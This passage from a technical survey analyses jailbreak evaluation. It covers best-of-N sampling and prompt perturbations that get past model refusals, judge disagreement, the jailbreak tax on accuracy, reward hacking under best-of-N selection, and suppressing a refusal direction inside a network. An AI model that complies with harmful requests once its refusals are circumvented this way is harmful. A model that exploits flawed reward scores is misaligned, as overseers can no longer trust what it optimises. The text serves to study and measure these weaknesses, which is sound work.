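Feng and colleagues' two judges disagreed less, but HarmBench's classifier gave the higher success rate at N = 1,000 in all six combinations of attack method and model, by 0.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The gap was largest on Llama 3.1 8B with random perturbations, where 2.4% of requests were still unanswered according to HarmBench's classifier and 12.0% according to the other judge. These shares differ fivefold, and Feng and colleagues' forecasts extend them to larger N. HarmBench's classifier was the stricter judge in Biroli's experiments and the more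 lenient one here, so knowing which judge was used isn't enough to tell whether a success rate is likely to be high or low.

### Willing but wrong

An answer can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it didn't run. These success rates measure a model's willingness to answer, not whether its answers are correct.

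StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt to separate the two. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of jailbreak methods on models without safety training. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreak methods lowered scores on ordinary knowledge questions, where there was nothing to refuse.

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to measure this loss of accuracy exactly. Few people can judge whether a dangerous set of instructions would work, so they trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreak methods to get past the refusals and checked the answers. Their jailbreak tax is

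(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. It counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school math problems, but under one jailbreak it solved only about 8% of those it answered, a tax of 91%. The methods that got past refusals most often weren't consistently better or worse at preserving accuracy, and the tax was about as high on a model with 405 billion parameters as on smaller ones.

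Another experiment used math problems reworded so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would lead it to refuse them. Two methods got answers to over 99% of these problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A judge that checks only for compliance would have recorded nearly perfect success.

More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable.

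The two studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, but they tested different models and jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, so someone who couldn't tell which way worked best would see larger losses. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40%, even on a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate the loss on practical work.

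The eight methods that Nikolić and colleagues tested didn't include best-of-N with random perturbations, so its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, is unknown. Repeated sampling doesn't make the chosen answer more accurate unless the evaluator can recognize a correct one. For example, a programmer can test each version of a function, but a judge that checks only for compliance might keep the first confident answer even if it's wrong.

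### Can two studies' success rates be compared?

Two published success rates can differ because the models or attacks differ, or only because the researchers counted success differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that a fair comparison requires both rates to estimate the same kind of quantity and each to measure it accurately.

Their example of the first problem is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on varying a model's decoding settings. On a version of Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method, with 392 answers sampled per request, and 31% for a rival, with only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per draw has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 draws, so the rates don't show which method is better.

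Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, sampling 49 answers per request at each setting. The average success rate of a single draw stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 draws rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Much of the advantage that Huang and colleagues attributed to particular settings came from sampling many times.

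In another test, plain repetition did nearly as well as elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that anyone who reports the best of several attempts should first show that a new method beats repetition.

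Many of those 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests may only show that the model answers reasonable questions.

Judges can also make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate for single draws, the expected measured rate is

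(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This implies that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers with a 16% false-alarm rate, and 90% of the second's with a 30% false-alarm rate. A real judge's error rates can also differ between models. Judges often mistook one style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

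With many draws, a tiny difference in false-alarm rates can make two equally safe models look very different. Suppose neither model ever gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.01% of one model's refusals and 0.1% of the other's. With one draw per request, their measured success rates would be nearly identical. At N = 1,000, they would be about 10% and 63%.

### What a report should state

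- **The number of draws.** A report should give N and say whether sampling stopped at the first flag. It should also give the success rate at N = 1 and at several larger values, so that readers can compare it with studies that used a different N.
- **The judge and its error rates.** Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method. The false-alarm rate should be per draw, with an upper limit if checkers found no errors. For example, 300 correctly classified refusals show only that the rate is probably below 1%.
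- **The share of answers that people checked.** Checkers should read a sample of unflagged answers as well as flagged ones, or misses will stay invisible. A separate figure for the hardest requests would show whether successes at large N are real.
- **The definition of harm.** A report should say whether partial answers count, whether answers have to be correct, and why each request in the test set is harmful.

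Testers should save every answer and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct published rates because researchers hadn't kept detailed enough records. Biroli could compare three definitions of success on the same 12 million answers only because he had kept every answer.

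## How far can picking from N draws change what a model does?

An evaluator can only keep an output the model has already produced, so N limits how far selection can move the result from the model's ordinary behavior. The limit is the same for an attacker looking for a harmful answer, a developer looking for a safe one, or a program that keeps the highest-scoring output.

### At most N times as likely

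Take any class of outputs, such as answers that contain a particular error, and let p be the chance that one draw belongs to it. If the kept output belongs to the class, at least one of the N draws did, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is also never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is Np. So

chance that the kept output belongs to the class ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np

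The bound holds however the evaluator chooses. Suppose p is one in a million. Selection can raise the chance to at most one in 10,000 with N = 100, and to at most about 1% with N = 10,000. With N = 1,000,000, the bound Np reaches 100% and sets no limit, but the tighter bound 1 − (1 − p)^N is about 63%.

Selection reaches the tighter bound only if the evaluator always prefers the class. The table shows how selection affects a class with p = 1% under three evaluators.

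| The evaluator | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the class | 1% | 2% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ignores the class | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always avoids the class | 1% | 0.01% | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

In the last row, the kept output belongs to the class only if all N draws do, which has probability p^N. With the same model and number of draws, picking can therefore make a harmful output much more common or almost eliminate it.

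Most evaluators rank outputs by a score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the winner for these evaluators. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than a given output, and p the probability of drawing that output. The output wins if all N draws score no higher than it and at least one of them is that output, which has probability F^N − (F − p)^N. When p is tiny, this is about N × F^(N−1) × p, so selection multiplies the output's probability by about N × F^(N−1).

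At N = 100, an output that outscores 99% of draws becomes about 37 times as likely. One that outscores 95% becomes somewhat less likely, and one that outscores 90% becomes about 1/300 as likely. Only outputs in roughly the top 4.5% of scores become more likely. Selection therefore makes an unwanted output more common only if it ranks high enough, and the required rank rises as N grows.

### The divergence bound

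Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection moves a model's output distribution from the original. It is the log of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For best-of-N, the calculation needs only the rank u of the winning score, on a scale from 0 to 1. One draw is equally likely to fall at any rank, while the winner of N draws has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average log of this density, which is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. For the winner, that average is −1/N, so the divergence is

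log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives 3.6 at N = 100, 8.2 at N = 10,000 and 12.8 at N = 1,000,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, though many earlier studies had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator prefers. Best-of-N picks the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, as with long answers.

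The divergence bound limits how much selection changes the model's outputs overall, but it protects much less against rare outputs. A distribution with a divergence of 3.6 from the original could give a one-in-a-million class a probability of about 31%, because a large change in one rare class adds little to the average. Best-of-100 has the same divergence limit but can't raise that class above 0.01%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also warn that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially with only a small divergence. The Np bound is therefore more useful than the divergence bound for rare harms.

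### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that deliberately limits selection. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as recorded human behavior, keeps the top fraction q by score, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action.

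A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative and averages k under the base distribution, it therefore averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Best-of-N makes an action at most N times as likely, so its average harm is at most Nk. A quantilizer with q = 1% and best-of-100 have the same limit, 100k, though best-of-100 picks from the top 1% only about 63% of the time.

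Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best choice in one sense. If the designer knows only that the average harm is at most k, all of the harm might lie in the action whose probability the method raises most, so no method with the same cap on that increase can guarantee less harm. Among methods with that cap, the quantilizer gets the highest score.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base rate of harm and the factor by which selection can multiply it. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% keeps the chance to at most one in 10,000. If the base distribution leads to disaster 1% of the time, the same quantilizer guarantees nothing. The designer also has to know k, which is difficult to estimate when the harm is rare. For a language model, the base distribution is the model's own output, which nobody has vetted action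 by action.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered scores that can miss benefits as well as harms. If the missed benefits have no upper limit but the missed harms do, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or taking the top-scoring action, never from a quantilizer between the two. If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution guarantees anything.

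Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task. Quantilizers did better than systems trained to get the highest score, which exploited the flaw in all three tasks. However, only the strictest quantilizer (q = 1%) clearly beat imitating the recordings, and only on the task of controlling a hopping robot. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee didn't strictly apply, because Carey trained networks to approximate each quantilizer from a limited set of recordings.

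### Where the bound stops

The Np bound assumes that every draw has the same chance p of belonging to the class. With random perturbations, p is an average over prompts, which can be far from the rate for the original wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that rate at five in a trillion for one Phi-4 request. The worst of the 25 paraphrases alone raises the average to at least 0.006%, about 12 million times the original rate. The bound still holds if p is this average.

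The bound also fails if the result of one draw affects the next. A six-digit lock has a million combinations. Someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right has at most a 0.006% chance of opening it in 60 tries. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, 60 tries are always enough, because each digit takes at most ten. These tries are not 60 draws from one distribution, because each click changes which combinations the person tries next.

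Reinforcement learning can also shift a model's outputs toward higher scores, by updating the model in many small steps. Gao and colleagues compared it with best-of-N. Best-of-N always samples from the original model, so its divergence from that model grows only with log N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

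Developers can also train a model on the outputs that best-of-N selects, as Meta did with Llama 2, according to Beirami and colleagues. If training reproduced the distribution of those outputs perfectly, the new model could produce a class of outputs with up to N times its old probability, and a second round could multiply that by up to N again. With N = 10, six rounds could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 63%, the same as picking from a million draws from the original model could.

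### Choosing by a score that is mostly right

Selection can raise the rate of bad outputs even when nobody intends it. Developers often rank answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model usually gives better answers higher scores, but it makes mistakes, and best-of-N favors answers it scores too high.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a reinforcement learning example in which a model has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare one first because of an irrelevant feature. Best-of-N gives the following results with the same numbers.

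| N | Good output | Mediocre output | Bad output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | 87% | 0.47 |

Picking from a few draws improves the average result because it filters out the mediocre output. With more draws, the average gets worse because the bad output almost always appears and gets picked. A tester who checked the score on ordinary outputs would find it right 98% of the time.

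Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, which they call overoptimization, in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, selected answers with those, and checked the winners against the large model's "true" scores. As N grew, the true score first rose and then fell. The gain over a single draw followed the formula

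gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, α measures how fast selection helps at first, and β measures how fast the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak comes at N = 100, the formula predicts that the gain returns to zero at around five million draws. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. A larger language model gained less from selection because it started from better answers, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

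### The top scores decide

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. With more draws, the winning answer is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes questions with a right answer by comparing the best-scoring correct answer with the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose a single draw is correct with probability p, and a correct answer outscores an incorrect one with probability w. With two draws, the selected answer is correct if both are correct, or if only one is correct and it outscores the other. The probability of this is p² + 2p(1 − p)w, which is higher than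 p exactly when w is above 50%. At large N, however, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers reach the highest scores.

| | Correct answers reach the highest scores | Incorrect answers reach the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers usually win in pairs | Accuracy improves steadily | Accuracy improves, then declines |
| Incorrect answers usually win in pairs | Accuracy declines, then improves | Accuracy declines steadily |

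If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, the group with the larger spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Yano and colleagues estimate the number of draws at which incorrect answers catch up as

exp((difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones and have a standard deviation of one point. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the best of them catches up with the best correct answer at around 3,000 draws. With a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens at around 7 draws. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether selection works at any practical N or fails after a few draws.

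Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reach a similar conclusion for answers of varying quality. They assume that each score equals the answer's true quality, which has an upper limit, plus a random error unrelated to quality. With normally distributed errors, more draws keep helping. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are fairly common, the selected answer's average quality eventually returns to that of a single draw, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors are instead largest for bad answers, picking the highest-scoring answer can do worse than picking at random.

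Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove only that it can't change direction more often than quality does as the score rises. Only this weaker claim is correct in general. Suppose answers are bad below the top 10% of scores, good from there to the top 0.1%, bad from there to the top 0.0001%, and good above that. Best-of-N then gives a good answer about 93% of the time at N = 30, about 3% at N = 30,000 and almost always at N = 100 million.

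### How often real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six combinations were all in code generation. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others did worse with any selection than with a single draw, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the losses.

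A limit on N can recover most of this loss. Gui and colleagues chose a limit for each combination using half the questions and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 draws, the limits raised accuracy by about 9 points on the six failing combinations, and by less than 1 point on average across all 65. An existing method that picks randomly but favors higher scores did about as well. The researchers' new measure of how reliable the top scores are predicted failures no better than ordinary ranking accuracy, within the uncertainty of the test.

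Choosing a limit this way requires answers already checked for correctness, but Yano and colleagues propose a method that doesn't. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled answers, assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stops sampling when the other is about to catch up. The method would stop at the wrong point if the reward model gave incorrect answers higher scores on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses a different cause, answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. It aims to make selection cautious about such answers without rejecting the good ones, as it says an earlier, more conservative method does.

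More human feedback also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with up to 8,192 draws and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge of true quality. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true score each reached at any N. Their theory predicts that the gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or with the square root of the divergence if that is smaller. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would then raise the achievable gain by only about 11%.

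The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the measurements and fitted clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows with M or its square root. A formula using log M itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the comparisons were noisy, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

A test with few draws can't show that a score is safe to use with many. Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model is wrong only about the top fraction δ of answers, its errors change average quality by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. This is the Np bound with the misjudged answers as the class. A flaw confined to the top one in 100,000 scores would change the average by at most about 0.03% of that range at N = 32, but it could determine the result in most selections at N = 100,000.

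## Is a trained refusal a low probability or a hard constraint?

Enough draws will eventually produce a harmful answer to a request if each draw has even a tiny chance, p, of producing one, but no number of draws will if p is exactly zero. A single refusal looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether safety training has made a harmful answer impossible or only unlikely.

On the low-probability reading, training moves probability from harmful answers to refusals but leaves every harmful answer possible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call this support-preserving alignment, where a distribution's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. They argue that no amount of reweighting can have the same effect as deleting the harmful answers.

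If a trained refusal is a rule with gaps, the model always refuses harmful requests that the rule covers. Its failures come from unusual inputs that the rule doesn't cover, such as oddly spelled requests.

The two readings differ in how q, the elicitation probability of one exact prompt, varies across wordings of a request. In the pure low-probability case, q is small and about the same for every wording. In the pure rule-with-gaps case, q is zero for nearly all wordings and close to 100% for a few.

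| Experiment | Low probability | Rule with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original wording | Success rate rises steadily with N | No successes, unless the original wording falls in a gap |
| Use a new perturbation each time | Rises about as fast as with the original wording | Rises with N as more draws land in gaps |
| Repeat a prompt that has already succeeded | Succeeds again at the same low rate | Succeeds nearly every time |

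When every draw uses a new perturbation, the chance of success within N draws depends only on the average of q, the probability that a given prompt succeeds. A curve of success against N therefore can't show whether refusal is a low probability or a hard constraint, but sampling a successful prompt repeatedly can.

### Results from repeated prompts

Hughes and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both got harmful answers by repeatedly sampling unchanged prompts. If refusal were a hard constraint with gaps, a prompt that fell in a gap should succeed almost at once, but many of these prompts took hundreds or thousands of draws. The low-probability reading is therefore right about at least some requests. The requests that never succeeded are consistent with either reading.

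Larsen found that between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one verdict across 20 answers. Some of this variation came from the judge, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose verdict changed on Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0. The other 72% to 82% of requests look as if they follow a fixed rule, but 20 refusals in a row show only that the model's compliance rate on a request is probably below 14%.

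The stability of a refusal also depends on the request. In Larsen's data, requests with obviously harmful words were slightly more stable than others, and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable. A simple classifier using only surface features, such as word length, could partly predict which requests would be unstable. It ranked an unstable request above a stable one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

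Prompts that had succeeded once on the 2024 models succeeded again between 15% and 46% of the time. That is far more often than a typical perturbation succeeds, but far less often than a prompt exploiting a true gap in a hard constraint would. The repeat rates therefore fit neither a pure low probability nor a pure hard constraint.

Refusal training does leave some gaps, though. On the Claude models, about half of the successful prompts also worked at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word.

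### Between the two readings

Biroli's barrier model, with a fixed barrier A for each request and a barrier h that varies between perturbations, makes it possible to place a model between the two extremes. If h averages 1/k, the per-draw rate p and the repeat rate R at a temperature of 1 are

p = e^(−A) × k ÷ (k + 1)

R = e^(−A) × (k + 1) ÷ (k + 2)

When k is large, h is always near zero, all perturbations work about equally well, and R is close to p. When k is small, most perturbations almost never work, so p is close to zero, but R stays at about half of e^(−A) because the successes come from the few perturbations that work well. The table applies the formulas to a request with each model's average fitted values.

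| Model | Highest possible q, e^(−A) | Per-draw rate, p | Repeat rate, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 7.7% | 33% |

Gemma's refusals come close to fitting the low-probability reading, since a prompt that has worked once is hardly more likely to work on another draw than any other prompt. Llama's refusals are the closest to a rule with gaps. Gemma and Qwen2.5 3B have almost the same success rate per draw, but a prompt that has worked once is nearly twice as likely to work again on Qwen as on Gemma.

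The table doesn't rank the models by safety, because Biroli set the perturbation strength separately for each model and the labels come from Granite Guardian, a judge whose flags were mostly wrong on the one model where he checked them by hand. The formula also can't describe the Claude results, because a q of at most 7% or 16% would mean that no prompt's most likely answer is harmful.

### Does softmax rule out a hard constraint?

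A trained refusal seems to be a low probability rather than a hard constraint, because softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Every harmful answer therefore has some chance of appearing, whatever the training.

The argument is mathematically correct, except that in the 32-bit arithmetic much software uses, a number below about 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes zero. But it applies equally to a model trained only on recipes, or to one with random weights, so it can't show what safety training achieves.

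A nonzero probability can also be extremely small. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10³⁰. A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day would produce it about once every billion billion years on average. Even choosing from a trillion samples would raise the chance to at most one in 10¹⁸. A probability that small works as a constraint for any purpose that involves sampling.

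The relevant probability is the total for all harmful answers, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them because there are a great many ways to word a harmful answer. If 10³⁰ different harmful answers each have a probability of one in 10³², the chance that a sample is one of them is 1%.

Many decoders set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero. The two most common methods, as defined in *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), are top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. The decoder sets every other token's probability to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one (*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, 2022).

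In the customer-service example from the tutorial on randomness, the model denied the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 95%, the other three steps together reach the threshold, so the model can never deny the request at that point.

Truncation can make a low probability of compliance look like a hard rule with exceptions. Suppose a model opens its answer with a refusal 97% of the time and with compliance 3% of the time. With top-p at 95%, the decoder discards the compliant opening. If a perturbation changes the chances to 90% and 10%, the refusal alone no longer reaches 95%, so the decoder keeps both openings. The chance of a compliant opening then jumps from zero to 10%, although the model's own probability rose only from 3% to 10%. Biroli turned truncation off in his experiments, so the rates in his fits come from the models themselves.

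Whether p is zero or just far below 1/N therefore matters little for repeated sampling. It matters more whether p stays small when the prompt's wording changes.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that a trained refusal is not a hard constraint. Their theorem is that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, in a sense they define, some prompt will make it behave badly almost all the time. The theorem doesn't cover how often random perturbations succeed.

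They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good, and assume that the model's distribution over text is a mixture:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The intuition is that the model blends training text from many sources, some toxic and some polite.

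A prompt shifts the blend in the same way that evidence shifts a probability:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = [w ÷ (1 − w)] × [P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt)]

Text raises the odds of the bad component if that component is much more likely than the good one to produce it. The theorem also depends on two other assumptions.

- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever text comes first.
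- For a sentence drawn from P₋, the log of the ratio between its probabilities under P₋ and P₊ averages more than some number D, however long the preceding text.

Each such sentence then multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^D. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following number of sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε:

[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] ÷ D

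The required prompt length grows only with the log of 1/w. Take D = 5, the low end of the range estimated for Llama models, and ε = 0.1. If w is one in a billion, five sentences are enough. If w is one in 10³⁰, sampling would take longer than the age of the universe, but a prompt of fifteen sentences is enough.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to best-of-n used as a defense, where the developer samples n answers and shows the user the best-behaved one. This adds log n to the sum in the brackets. With n = 100 and D = 5, the prompt needs about one more sentence. A preset instruction to behave well helps more, because the required prompt length then grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

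They also tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. Because nobody can extract the components from a real model, they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The chat model's behavior moved toward the stand-in's within about three sentences, roughly as predicted. The estimate of D was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. They conjecture that safety training might therefore make bad behavior rarer but easier to reach with the right prompt.

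### How much the theorem proves

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the equation for P assumes almost nothing. The result depends mainly on the other two assumptions. The first requires a component that behaves badly after every possible text, including a polite conversation or an instruction to be kind. Assuming that such a component exists already assumes much of the conclusion. The softmax argument doesn't show that one exists, because a model can give every harmful sentence a positive probability without having a persistently harmful component.

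The second requires the two components to stay distinct no matter how long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues say that if the difference between them shrinks as the text gets longer, the required prompt length may no longer grow with the log of 1/w. A very safe model might then need a prompt longer than it can accept.

The experiments don't close this gap. They covered two behaviors, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and neither involves refusing a dangerous request. They also used a separately trained model in place of the component the theory assumes. The match with theory therefore shows that text in a certain style pulls a model toward that style, but not that a real model contains such a component.

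The proof constructs its prompt by drawing text from P₋, which an outsider can't do directly. It also covers only the next sentence that a model writes, and it doesn't apply if training brings w to zero. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a similar claim, that a model can still be jailbroken after training on human preferences, but it also relies on assumptions, including that the model's outputs are semantically meaningful. Both theorems give good reason to doubt that a tiny rate for one wording will hold for all wordings, though neither can establish that a particular model is breakable.

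### What safety training changes

Biroli ran his perturbations on Qwen2.5 7B before and after its safety training, at the same perturbation strength. In his fits, a typical request had a per-draw rate of about 49% on the base model and about 1.2% on the trained one. The comparison is loose because he sampled 800 answers to each of 100 requests from the base model, but 30,000 answers to each of 400 requests from the trained one.

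The labels make the comparison even looser. Only Granite Guardian scored the base model's outputs, and we don't know how many of its flags were false positives. A base model continues text instead of answering, so some flagged outputs may only have elaborated on the request. On the trained model, the typical rate falls to 0.23% with HarmBench's stricter classifier and to 0.12% when both judges must agree.

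Training also widened the differences in difficulty between requests. On the base model, a request two standard deviations easier than the typical one had a rate of 92%, and one two standard deviations harder had a rate of 26%. On the trained model, the rates were 41% and 0.04%. If the order of difficulty stayed the same, training roughly halved the rate for the easiest requests and divided it by about 700 for the hardest.

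After training, the wording of a request also mattered more. On the base model, the formulas for p and R give a per-draw rate of 50% and a repeat rate of 51%, so all perturbations worked about equally well. On the trained model, R was almost five times p. The gap-like pattern of refusals, in which the model complies at very different rates for different versions of the same request, therefore seems to come from training.

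### Requests that never failed

Some requests may never succeed, however many samples are drawn. In Biroli's run of 10,000 draws per request on the trained Qwen2.5 7B, 4 of the 400 requests never succeeded according to Granite Guardian, 25 never did according to HarmBench's classifier, and 43 never did when both had to agree. After 10,000 failures, the success rate for each of these requests is probably below 0.03%.

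Biroli fitted a log-normal curve to success rates from a separate run with the same model and the same two judges. If 400 requests followed that curve, about 47 would have no success in 10,000 draws, even though every request would have a success rate above zero. The observed 43 is therefore about what we would expect without a hard constraint on certain topics, though it doesn't rule one out.

### Refusal inside the network

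A model's internals can provide evidence that sampling can't. A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers, and a single number measures how strongly the pattern is present.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in the activations of each chat model they tested that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models therefore still had the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, which is consistent with the low-probability reading.

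A single graded signal could also explain why the experiments fit neither reading neatly. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural log of the odds of refusing equals the strength of the signal. The model then complies about once in 22,000 draws at a strength of 10 and about once in 150 at a strength of 5. A perturbation that weakens the signal from 10 to 5 makes compliance almost 150 times as likely, but the model still refuses more than 99% of the time, so compliance would look like a low-probability event. A perturbation that weakens the signal to −5 makes the model comply more than 99% of the time, which would look like a gap in a hard constraint.

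Later work has complicated the view that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes eleven kinds of refusal, each with its own direction but with a shared core.

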